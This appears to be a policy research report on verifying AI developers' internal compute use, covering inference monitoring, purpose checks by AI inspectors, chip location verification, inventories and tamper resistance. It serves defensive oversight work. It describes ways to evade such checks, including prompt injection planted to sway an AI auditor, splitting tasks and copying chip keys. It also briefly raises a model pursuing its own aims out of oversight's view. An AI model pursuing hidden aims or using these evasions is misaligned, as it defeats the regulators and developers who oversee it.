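If 1,000 chips are training, three out of four alarms are false. A day contains 2,880 30-second windows, so continuous monitoring would produce about 8.7 million false alarms a day, too many for any regulator to investigate one by one.

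Requiring several alarms in a row would help a lot if the errors were independent. The chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.0306<sup>3</sup>, or about 1 in 35,000. If 1,000 chips were secretly training, the verifier would wrongly flag about three other chips in the fleet and still catch about 967 of the 1,000.

But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a permitted job that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next. If 1% of the 99,000 chips doing permitted work run a job that the classifier always mistakes for training, 990 chips will keep triggering alarms however long the verifier waits. The verifier would have to investigate that job once and then refit the classifier to recognise it, or raise the alarm threshold and accept that it will miss more training.

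A verifier can make fewer decisions by monitoring larger units. A large training run occupies hundreds or thousands of chips together, so a verifier could judge whole jobs instead of single chips. With one meter per building, a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window gives each building about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues' test, which covers a full day at a time, raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

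An inconclusive alarm can also be useful. If a cluster's declared inference repeatedly looks like training, the verifier can select more of that cluster's logs for re-execution. A false alarm places little burden on the developer. The classifier only has to be accurate enough to guide the choice of logs, because re-execution can establish whether the cluster was training.

### Reinforcement learning and research agents

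The four studies treat training and inference as separate activities, but in reinforcement learning the model's attempts at tasks are inference that feeds directly into its training. None of them lists reinforcement learning among its workloads. Kimpson counts a five-second window as training only if it contains a complete optimiser step, so a chip that spends all day generating attempts would count as doing inference.

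A reinforcement-learning run might use 10,000 accelerators, with 8,000 generating attempts and 2,000 updating the weights. A perfect classifier would label 2,000 accelerators as training and 8,000 as inference, although all 10,000 are helping to produce a better model. If the same chips alternated between nine minutes of generation and one minute of updates, the classifier would label about a tenth of the time windows as training. A developer could therefore accurately report a small training share while using most of its compute to improve its models.

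If a rule counted generating text for reinforcement learning as training, the verifier would need to trace where the text went or notice that the chips kept loading new weights. A network tap might provide evidence of either, but power draw alone probably would not.

The distinction helps even less with enforcing a cap on research agents, because the agents' work is inference. Suppose a developer has 60,000 accelerators in training and 40,000 in inference, and research agents may use at most 10% of the total. In one case, the agents use 9,000 accelerators and customers use 31,000. In another, the agents use 25,000 and customers use 15,000. The developer breaks the rule only in the second case, but a perfect classifier would report 60% training and 40% inference in both.

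Agents also start training experiments. A classifier could detect such an experiment but not whether an agent or an engineer started it, because the power trace would be the same. Total inference use puts an upper limit on the chips running the agents themselves, so a cluster with only 5% of its chips in inference could not be breaking a 10% cap on agents. A company with millions of customers will have far more inference than that, and a verifier would need evidence of who sent the requests and what they were for to separate out the agents' share.

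## Establishing what internal inference was for

Suppose one agent uses model M to tune the code that will train M's successor, while another uses M to fix a bug in a customer's payroll software. A power probe could not distinguish the two jobs, and both would pass re-execution because M wrote both answers. The jobs differ only in the text of the requests and in where the code goes afterwards.

Cankaya considers an approved model doing forbidden work the hardest violation to detect. He expects that a system able to catch it could also catch unapproved models and secret training. A verifier can check a model against a list just by comparing hashes, but has to use judgement to decide what the model's output was for. A regulator could write rules that do not mention purpose. Alternatively, it could require software to record a declared purpose for every request, or have an AI system read a sample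 of the requests.

### Rules that do not mention purpose

The simplest such rule is a list of approved models. In Cankaya's version, a standard set of safety tests could determine which models are listed, and the list would also cover scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Microsoft's Azure cloud already has a similar service, which runs a language model in a confidential virtual machine under a public policy, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). The policy names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference, but *Beyond Training* found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has documented offering it.

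A list of approved models limits what the models can do, but not what staff use them for. A coding model that passes every safety test may be as good at rewriting training code as at fixing payroll software. Approving the scaffolding as well would help. An approved payroll setup might hold passwords only for the payroll code, so an agent using it could not open the training code. The rule would then limit access, which a verifier can check in configuration files.

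Another option is to give research agents their own hardware. If a developer has 100,000 accelerators and a 10% cap on research agents, it could put 10,000 accelerators in a research pool and give only that pool network links to the training code and the training clusters. The verifier would count the chips and check the cables, and nobody would have to classify individual requests. This would waste some capacity, because the developer could not lend idle chips to its researchers when customer demand fell at night. A budget in chip-hours for each pool would allow such loans if the developer logged them.

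Separate pools work only if research requests stay in the research pool, but an engineer could paste training code into the company's public chatbot. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that an inference-only pool could also generate and score attempts for reinforcement learning. However, a strict list of approved models would bar the developer from loading the updated weights.

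A regulator could also cap all internal inference, whatever it is for. Suppose internal inference takes up 17,000 of the developer's 100,000 accelerators: 8,000 for AI research, 5,000 for software tools that the whole company shares, and 4,000 for unrelated work such as payroll. The developer would break a 10% cap even though its research agents use only 8%. The cap would also restrict safety research, which the regulator probably wants more of. But if all internal inference is under the cap, the research agents' share must be too, so a verifier would need to check what the inference was for only when a developer exceeds the cap.

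### Recording a declared purpose

A developer that exceeds a cap on all internal inference needs a way to separate research from its other internal work. It could require every request to pass through an access check that records a purpose. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes how to prove that such a check ran. A public program containing the check starts inside a TEE, which hashes it. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, so the hash identifies the check without revealing anything about the agent. For each response, the TEE signs a report containing the program's hash and a hash of the input and output. Anyone with the public code can confirm that the check ran for that response.

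The paper's aim is to reassure an agent's users, but a similar program could control internal access to M:

1. An agent sends a request with its identity and a purpose from a fixed list, such as "model research", "safety research", "shared tools" or "other products".
2. The access check confirms that this agent may use this purpose, and refuses the request if not.
3. If the request passes, the check sends it to M and receives the answer.
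4. The check hashes the request, answer and purpose together and adds a signed entry to the log.

Tens of thousands of agents make too many requests for people to label by hand, so software would have to assign most labels according to the project that started each agent. An agent started by another agent should inherit that agent's label. Otherwise, a research project could run some of its agents under a different label. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes disclosures that cover usage, and the totals for each label would fit there.

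The developer could still sign false labels, but these become less useful if an agent's access depends on its label. An agent labeled "payroll" would get passwords only for the payroll code, so it could not do much research on the training code. The developer could copy the training code into the payroll project, but the copy would appear in records that the verifier may sample. Cankaya wants to treat all of the developer's labels as unproven claims that help the verifier decide what to examine.

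The agents' code is usually private, so the verifier cannot inspect it directly. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a solution in which a language model inside a TEE reads the private code, looks for problems such as backdoors, and attaches its score to the code's hash. Any later attestation with the same hash is linked to that audit. A language model could use the same method to check that the payroll agent's code has no route to the training code, but it would have to repeat the check whenever the code changed.

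### Why the definition has to come first

The labels also need definitions. Suppose that in March an agent on the payroll team speeds up a program for loading large files, and the company adds the faster version to its shared library. In May, the team training M's successor starts using it, and their training run finishes sooner. Whether the agent's work in March was AI research depends on the definition:

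| AI research use means that... | Was the March work research? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| whoever started the agent intended to improve a model | No | The developer can misstate the intention |
| the agent changed code in a training project | No | The developer can keep useful code in other projects |
| a training run later used the result | Yes, but nobody knew until May | Permitted work can become a violation afterwards |
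| the work could substantially speed up AI research | Arguable | Competent reviewers will disagree |

Several inspectors could read the March record correctly and still reach different verdicts, and a more capable inspector would not solve this.

The definition can also decide whether the developer has broken the rule. If work on shared tools does not count as research, the developer with 17,000 accelerators in internal inference uses 8% of its compute for research agents. If it does count, the figure is 13%, which is over the cap. If the two sides don't agree on a definition before an alarm goes off, each will probably argue for the one that suits it.

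Counting everything that ever contributes to a training run would include most of the company's computing. A compromise might be to judge each request by what the developer knew when the request ran, and to count work on shared tools at an agreed fraction. If that fraction were one half, the developer would be at 10.5%, slightly over the cap. The fraction is arbitrary, like the shares accountants use to divide overheads between departments, but the developer would know it in advance, and a verifier could apply it without determining what anyone intended.

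### An inspector with a limited verdict

Once the two sides agree on definitions, an AI system could also judge the purpose of the records that the verifier samples for re-execution. *If you can't trust then verify* describes an auditor computer that can run any analysis on its small sample but sends out only a signed message confirming that the exchange complied with the treaty and that the re-run matched. Before the auditor receives any records, each side could check the auditor's attestation for itself, as in *Double Blind Evals* (2026).

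*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype inspector built and tested at ARIA, a British government research agency. An outside party's AI agent sends questions to an auditor, a language model designed to run in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The auditor can list, read and search the owner's files, but it can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer reveals at most two bits of information, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits, far too little to copy a model's weights or a large body of code. The owner hashes every file before the session starts, and the audit aborts if the owner swaps one partway through.

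Rowstron tested the system on 21 computer science papers with publicly available code, which he treated as private. The outside agent broke five broad questions about each paper into simple ones for the auditor. Two of the five were whether the code implemented the paper and whether there was good evidence that the code had produced the published results. The system answered yes to these two questions in 37 of 42 cases, and the other five answers looked correct when a person checked them. When Rowstron supplied the wrong paper, the system correctly answered no all 42 times.

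The other three questions were about whether the code was complete, how good it was and whether its cryptography was correct. Their answers should not depend on which paper the system had, but 18 of the 63 changed when Rowstron supplied the wrong one. He thinks these were mostly borderline cases. A coding tool with full access to the files disputed 11 of the original 63 answers. In one case, the system had judged a project complete, but the tool found that its source files were empty skeletons. The tool agreed with all 42 answers to the first two questions, but it seems to have used the same model as the system, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so the two may make the same mistakes.

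Judging whether an agent's work counts as AI research seems more like judging code quality than checking whether code matches a paper. If so, a verifier should expect a fair number of unstable verdicts, although precise definitions would reduce them.

The prototype also lacked some of the protection that a real audit would need. Rowstron's processor did not support the necessary kind of TEE, so he emulated both the TEE and its attestation. The auditor also sent the files it read to Google's model over the internet, and an AI developer would be very unlikely to send records of its research to a competitor. Rowstron's alternative is to run a small open model inside the TEE, but he acknowledges that frontier models perform much better.

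Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which Anthropic's Claude acted as a different kind of inspector. They gave Claude recordings of a chip's power draw, utilisation, memory, clock speeds and temperature. Claude judged whether the job was training or inference and how large the model was. It also reported its confidence and the signals it had relied on. Cankaya gives no accuracy figure. Even perfect accuracy would not show what the inference was for, because none of these signals contains a prompt or an answer.

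| Inspector | What it reads | What it decides | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowstron | Files of code | Whether the code fits a description | Rejected all the wrong papers; 18 of 63 more subjective answers changed |
| Hausenloy and Li | Telemetry from a chip | Training or inference, and model size | No figure in Cankaya's description |
| Purpose check | Prompts, answers, files the agent changed, project records | Whether the work was AI research under an agreed definition | Neither demonstration tested this |

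Anthropic's Clio comes closer in one respect, because it analyses what customers use Claude for. Cankaya notes that only high-level summaries reach Anthropic's staff, and that the company has deliberately not connected Clio to automatic enforcement. A purpose check, by contrast, would have to judge individual records, and those judgments could lead to penalties for a developer. Researchers could test whether an inspector is good enough by having experienced engineers label a few thousand real agent sessions under the agreed definition, then comparing the inspector's verdicts with theirs. If the engineers often disagreed with each other, the definition would need more work before researchers could attribute mismatches to the inspector.

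### Inspector errors

For a ban, the verifier only has to find one violation. For a cap, it has to estimate how much of the declared non-research work is really research. If the verifier knows the inspector's error rates, it can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the developer declares 8,000 accelerators for research agents and 50,000 for other inference. The verifier samples records from the 50,000 in proportion to chip time, and the inspector flags 7% of them as research. If the inspector catches 90% of research and wrongly flags 3% of everything else, the true share of research is about 4.6%, or 2,300 accelerators. That brings the total for research agents to 10,300, just over the 10% cap. But if the false-alarm rate is 6%, the true share is 1.2% and the total is about 8,600, which is under the cap, so a developer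 accused of breaking it would dispute the error rates first.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, according to commenters on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the version of Cankaya's draft on the web forum LessWrong. One doubts that random sampling would deter cheating if the detector is an AI inspector rather than a fixed limit on operations or a list of approved models. In this commenter's view, the inspector would raise so many false alarms that a cheating developer could persuade the verifier to disregard them. Another adds that a cheater would not have to avoid the samples if it kept its violations about as rare as the false alarms. These are strong objections to acting on single verdicts, but weaker ones if an alarm only leads to a closer look at the same records.

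A third commenter points out that Cankaya's draft assumes any cheating is done by people, but a model could pursue its own aims through permitted channels while its developer obeys every rule. This problem matters more for internal use than for treaties. Such a model may not be deterred by the risk of being caught, so an agent should have no control over its own label. The developer would also have good reason to want the inspector for its own protection.

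Negotiators in the 1963 test-ban talks faced a similar problem. According to War on the Rocks, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Deciding how much uncertainty to accept was a political judgement, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. A regulator might decide that the purpose of internal inference is too uncertain to enforce rules based on it, and settle for a cap on all internal inference.

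### Manipulation and appeals

A developer could also try to influence the auditor by planting text in the records that instructs it to return a favourable verdict, a method known as prompt injection. Rowstron sees no way to prevent this, because the auditor has to read the original files to do its job. He instead tries to make the attempt risky. The owner has committed to the files in advance, and both the owner and the auditor sign a record of everything the auditor read, so any planted text remains as evidence. The outside party can also ask the auditor whether the files contain such instructions.

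The auditor's reasoning goes into a sealed report that only the developer can decrypt, for instance to defend itself in court. That suits a developer that wants to prove its innocence. A regulator would need a rule requiring the developer to decrypt the report on request. Otherwise, a developer under suspicion would decide whether anyone saw the evidence.

A simpler way to evade inspection is to split a research task into small requests that each look harmless. Inspectors should therefore read whole sessions and the project's other recent work, which takes longer. Rowstron's audits of entire code bases took about 20 to 85 minutes each. At 20 minutes a session, 3,000 sessions would take 1,000 hours, or about a day for 42 inspectors running in parallel.

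Cankaya's main reply to both kinds of deception is that the verifier can re-examine old records with newer software. A developer that fools this year's inspector could still be caught by a later one for as long as the rules require it to keep the records. That risk deters a company that expects to exist in five years. But it would not stop research in time if the violation was discovered only after the developer had trained the next model. Cankaya also leaves open whether inspectors will improve as quickly as the models whose work they judge.

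Disputed verdicts could go to human reviewers, who would read the record in a secure room inside the developer's building, under limits that protect staff privacy. If the inspector wrongly flagged 3% of 3,000 honest sessions, the reviewers would have about 90 cases to read, which a small team could manage. They should also read a random sample of the sessions the inspector cleared. Otherwise, nobody would know how much research the inspector misses, and the verifier could not correct its estimate of the developer's true research share.

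## Location checks and accounting for every chip

Re-running records, monitoring power and inspecting sessions work only on chips the verifier knows about. To find the others, the verifier needs a list of the developer's chips that does not come only from the developer, and a way to confirm where each chip is. Work on export control has already produced a method for confirming locations.

### What a fast reply proves

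Delay-based location verification relies on the speed limit for any signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual version, which uses "landmark" servers at known places:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
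4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a landmark receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal has travelled at most about 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. A circle of that radius around a landmark in Singapore contains all of peninsular Malaysia but no part of mainland China.

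The result is only an upper limit on the chip's distance, because many things slow a reply down. Cables rarely run straight, routers hold data in queues, and the chip needs time to compute the signature, so a chip 300 km away may well take 10 milliseconds to answer. Its owner can also delay the reply on purpose, but that only widens the circle where the chip could be, and a chip that suddenly answers its nearest landmark more slowly than usual is worth investigating. Nobody can make the signal arrive early, so reply times can show that a chip is near a landmark but never that it is far away. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must lie inside every circle.

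The formula assumes that signals travel through fibre. Radio and laser links through the air carry signals about one and a half times as fast, so a 10-millisecond round trip could cover 1,500 km each way. A verifier that suspects a developer of building such a link should use the higher speed.

According to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, locating a chip by network round-trip time is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and it is precise enough for export control. GPS signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. The lack of precision matters more within one country, because the round-trip times for two buildings 20 km apart differ by only a fifth of a millisecond, and ordinary network delays can easily exceed that. Telling a declared building from an undeclared one nearby would probably require a landmark inside the declared building.

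The signature ties a reply to a particular chip. If someone copied the chip's key, a cheap computer next to the landmark could sign every reply on time while the chip was anywhere in the world. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat protecting the key as the main security problem. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that people with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. An AI developer has physical access to its chips for years, and one that designs its own accelerators might keep copies of the keys from the start. Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

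### Tracking chips abroad

Nvidia already sells a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that does some of this but cannot switch chips off. It announced the tool in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that customers install a small open-source program on their servers, which reads data from the GPUs and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the tool also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact. TRT World reported that, before the launch, an Nvidia official told reporters the software would estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers.

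The tool, which was voluntary at first, covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by Nvidia's count. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use the tool to show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would take effect or how it would check locations during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not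 disclosed any penalties either.

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would have to report suspected diversions. The bill leaves the tracking method open, so site inspections or sworn statements from companies could satisfy it. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. In early December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to keep it in the final defence package. Congress had not yet passed the package.

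The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, quotes the association's description of the required mechanisms as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately assured him that the company could comply, though they never put it in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, as Infobae reports from an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia's announcement has since made "infeasible" hard to defend. The "untested" objection still has some force, because the number of GPUs enrolled does not show how many diversions the tool would catch.

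In September 2026, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, published a comparison of the costs and benefits of remote checks of this kind and physical inspections, the two methods they rate best. They found the remote checks more cost-effective, and concluded that the best system would probably add a small number of inspections to them. In earlier estimates cited by Transformer, the research institute IAPS put the cost of the firmware update at under $1 million. It also estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year in total.

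That comparison concerns exported chips, which may be scattered among many buyers in many countries. A leading AI developer keeps most of its accelerators in a fairly small number of very large buildings, where one visit can cover tens of thousands of chips, so inspections may be much better value for checking internal use. Neither the Act nor Nvidia's November requirement would help much with this, because both concern chips outside the United States. An American developer's data centre in Texas would be exempt from tracking that a smaller company's data centre in Malaysia had to accept.

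### From locations to an inventory

A location check doesn't show what a chip is doing. A GPU in its declared rack can answer every challenge on time while running an unapproved model. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Fleet Intelligence collects some evidence of activity, including power draw and utilisation. However, these readings pass through servers that the chips' owner controls.

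Location is more useful as support for an inventory, a list of every accelerator with its identity, its owner and its place. Scher and Thiergart recommend building the list from the supply chain instead of searching for hidden data centres, which may be hard to find. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so the chips are easiest to count where they are made. After that, inspectors or location checks have to keep track of them. For each site, the verifier can keep a running balance:

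expected count = last count + deliveries − documented removals

Suppose inspectors counted 100,000 accelerators in January. By June, the seller has reported 20,000 deliveries and the developer has documented 6,000 removals, so there should be 114,000. If the inspectors find only 113,400, the developer has to account for the other 600, which may be awaiting repair or running in another building. The delivery figures must come from the seller, because a developer that reported both deliveries and removals could always make the expected total match the count. Google designs its own TPUs, so the inspectors would have to get delivery figures for them from the factory that makes them.

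Inspectors can check a sample of chips instead of every one, but they must sample in two directions, as auditors do in a warehouse. To detect missing chips, they pick random entries from the list and look for those chips in the racks. If 1% of the listed chips are gone, checking 300 entries gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, by the same formula as for false log records. To detect chips that the developer never declared, they pick racks at random and look up the chips on the list. Neither check can detect chips in a building that the inspectors don't know about.

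Chips also have to be tracked in the months between visits. Scher and Thiergart suggest security cameras to confirm that declared chips stay in their data centres. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring systems repeatedly check that they are still together, so moving one undetected would require moving them all. These checks don't reveal where the systems are, but if inspectors have already visited the site, they could show that the systems counted there are still together.

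Official records can miss many chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. Typically, a shell company in a third country imports the chips legally and then disappears. An American developer has little reason to smuggle, because it can buy as many chips as it can afford. But if a rule limited its research computing, the developer could similarly buy chips through a shell company.

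### Power and network totals

An electricity meter gives a rough check on the number of chips in a building. If each accelerator uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 10,000 of them need about 14 megawatts. If the building draws 20 megawatts, it must contain other equipment, and the developer should be able to show the inspectors what it is. This check needs only the total, which the electricity company can supply independently, although the same meter could also feed a power-based classifier.

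The check is too coarse to detect a small number of undeclared chips. A hundred extra accelerators would add 0.14 megawatts, or 1%, and a warm afternoon could add more than that to the cooling load. A developer could also declare all its chips at a low level of activity and then run them harder than declared, which would raise the power draw without changing the number of chips.

Inspectors can also look for undeclared buildings by tracing the high-capacity cables that leave a declared one and asking what is at the other end. Gloria Z points out that a cable's bandwidth physically limits how much data can pass through it, whatever software the developer runs. Scher and Thiergart would use that limit to make some chips unsuitable for large training runs. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry prompts and answers,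 but not the weight corrections that chips exchange during training.

A verifier could then pay less attention to those chips when looking for a hidden training run, but not when looking for hidden research agents. A group of 128 chips can run a capable model by itself, and its agents would need to send out only text.

### Comparing declared work with capacity

Once the verifier has a reliable count, it can ask whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' time. This is resource accounting, or "compute accounting". In Scher and Thiergart's outline, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and lets the verifier check the entries. It then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation:

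unexplained chip-hours = number of chips × hours − chip-hours of verified work

A fleet of 10,000 GPUs has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can confirm 95% of them, the other 5% is equivalent to 500 GPUs running all month. That gap may be acceptable for a limit on very large training runs, but not for a ban on using one particular model.

The developer could also hide work inside the hours it has declared. Suppose a job takes seven hours but the log records ten. The chip then has three hours for undeclared work, and re-running the job may still confirm that its output is correct. The verifier should therefore time the re-run on the same type of chip and compare it with the logged duration. More subtly, the developer could run the declared job inefficiently, so that it takes the full ten hours but leaves enough capacity to run a second job at the same time.

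Counting arithmetic operations instead of hours would expose both tricks, but legitimate jobs rarely come close to a chip's rated speed, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. If a fleet typically reaches 40% of its rated speed, a count of operations leaves 60% of capacity unexplained even when nobody is cheating. Counting hours leaves much less unexplained, but hours are easier to pad, so a verifier would do best to record both, along with the speed that each kind of job normally reaches.

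### Testing chips that are supposed to be idle

Chips will have been idle for part of the unexplained time, and a verifier can check this with a timed memory challenge, which is similar to Monfared and colleagues' test of free memory but stricter. The challenge works because a chip running a large model has to keep its share of the weights in fast memory, which leaves less room for anything else.

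A device that the verifier trusts would fill the chip's memory with random data. It would then send the chip a new random number and require, by a deadline, a hash of that number together with all the data. Random data cannot be compressed, and the chip cannot recreate it, so the chip can answer only if it has stored the data.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. If half of it holds a secret model, only 40 gigabytes of the random data will fit, and the rest has to be stored elsewhere in the server. The chip can read all of its own memory in about 25 milliseconds. Fetching the other 40 gigabytes over the usual connection to the rest of the server would take more than 600 milliseconds. A deadline of 200 milliseconds would separate the two cases, provided the hash is quick to compute.

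Links between neighbouring GPUs are fast enough that one GPU could store data for another. To prevent this, the verifier would challenge the whole group at the same moment. Simultaneous testing also helps account for every chip. If a developer copied the keys of 100 GPUs and moved the GPUs to another site, a computer could still sign replies for them, but it would need enough fast memory to answer 100 challenges at once.

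A successful reply shows only that the memory was free at that moment. The developer could unload its model when the challenge begins and reload it a few seconds later, so the challenges have to be frequent and unannounced. A busy chip would have to stop work and clear its memory to take part, so the test is best suited to chips that the developer has declared idle. Chips missing from the list never receive a challenge.

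### How much 1% could do

Suppose the developer has 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and 1% of them are undeclared. Those 100 GPUs together perform 100 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. To reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, they need 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days.

The same 1% becomes much more serious as the fleet grows:

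| Total GPUs | Undeclared GPUs | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 116 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 116 days |

These times assume that the GPUs run at full rated speed. At 40% of that speed, the times would be 2.5 times as long, so 116 days would become about 290.

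For a rule about training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, an inventory that is 99% complete is good enough for a fleet of 10,000 GPUs and probably for one of 100,000, because a secret run on the missing chips would take years and its result would be out of date. It is not good enough for a fleet of a million, where 1% is 10,000 chips. Regulators may do better to set the permitted error as a number of chips instead of a percentage.

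Research agents need far less computing than a frontier training run. At the 2,000 tokens per second per GPU that Cankaya and colleagues assume in their storage estimate, 100 hidden GPUs could produce 200,000 tokens a second, enough for 4,000 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. By comparison, roughly 30,000 agents work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A number of hidden chips that hardly matters for a training limit could therefore support a substantial research effort. Hidden chips would matter less for a cap set at 10% of all compute, because hiding 1% of the fleet could change the true share by only about one percentage point.

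### Rented chips and chips in other countries

An inventory lists chips by owner and location, but a developer can use chips that belong to someone else. If it rents 5,000 accelerators from a cloud company, they may all be where the company declared them and pass every location check, but the verifier also needs to know who used them.

Export controls have run into the same problem. Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in other countries without importing any, and ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that this supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute. In November 2026, the Commerce Department capped the computing power that Chinese companies can rent and required licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. ChinaTalk notes that the rental cap doesn't apply inside the US, so Chinese customers could move from Malaysia to data centres in Northern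 Virginia. The Standard reports that a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department explicit authority over such rentals.

For internal use, the natural remedy is to have the developer declare how many chip-hours it rented from each cloud company, and each cloud company declare how many it supplied to each customer. Any chip-hours that appear in only one set of records would need an explanation. Cloud companies would have to identify the real customer behind a subsidiary or contractor, much as banks have to identify who owns an account. They would also have to report rentals at home as well as abroad, or the scheme would have the same gap as the November rule.

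A minimum size below which data centres need not report would be convenient but hard to set. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could be used together for a large training run, so even fairly small data centres may need monitoring. Research agents make this harder because they can work at separate sites without a fast connection between them. A developer could rent a few hundred accelerators from each of 20 providers and stay below most thresholds, so the verifier would have to add up each customer's use across all providers.

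When a developer uses its own chips in another country, remote checks would still work if there were a landmark nearby. The Chip Security Act would probably cover American chips there. Inspections would need the host government's consent. The regulator could require the developer to get that consent before moving any chips, since the developer is still subject to the law at home.

Renting in secret also leaves evidence outside the data centre. Renting 5,000 accelerators for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $88 million, which a company would find hard to keep out of its accounts. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for a wide range of claims. Lawyers, accountants and engineers would handle an undeclared contract of this size, and any of them could report it.

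## Resistance to tampering by the chips' owner

Attestations, on-chip logs and signed replies to location checks depend on a secret key inside the chip and on circuits that work as designed. A developer with the staff and tools to open its chips might copy a key or alter a circuit, and could then put valid signatures on false reports.

### The intruder that vendors had in mind

As Gloria Z explains, the designers of TEEs mainly wanted to stop software attacks, such as a cloud company's administrator trying to read a customer's data. A rogue employee might also attack the chip itself, but the cloud company deters that with locked cages and cameras.

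When a regulator checks a developer's internal use of its chips, the developer owns the cages and cameras that guard them, and an employee who opens a chip may be following orders. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has historically protected users from outsiders, while in this case the users could be the attackers.

Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated the protections of commercial TEEs. Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its confidential mode was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) cites the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, as saying that these systems are generally not meant to resist such attacks. Ansari also quotes RAND's 2024 report on export control, which found that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation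 of the GPU itself from physical attack".

Petrie and Aarne think attested software could be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. They would not rely on it against a sophisticated opponent with unrestricted access to the hardware.

### Three levels of adversary

How much protection a verifier needs depends on what the developer would be willing to do. The table adapts the threat models of Ansari and of Petrie and Aarne to internal use.

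| Adversary | What it might do | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that wants to avoid embarrassment | Read unclear rules in its own favour; leave convenient gaps in the monitoring software | Secure boot, signed firmware, attestation and source-code review |
| A firm willing to cheat in secret | Exploit a firmware flaw that it could pass off as a bug; tamper with a few chips and report them lost | The same, plus tamper-evident enclosures, random inspections, outside sensors and rewards for whistleblowers |
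| A state-backed programme | Assign hundreds of specialists; plant a weakness in the chip's design or at the factory | Guards, intelligence work and hardware from several independent sources |

Ansari expects commercial firms to attack mostly through software, and secure boot and signed firmware can in principle defend against such attacks. In Ansari's scheme, the least capable attackers expected to use physical attacks are well-resourced groups outside government. But a leading AI developer has more money and hardware engineers than almost any such group, so it seems safer to assume that it could also attack its chips physically.

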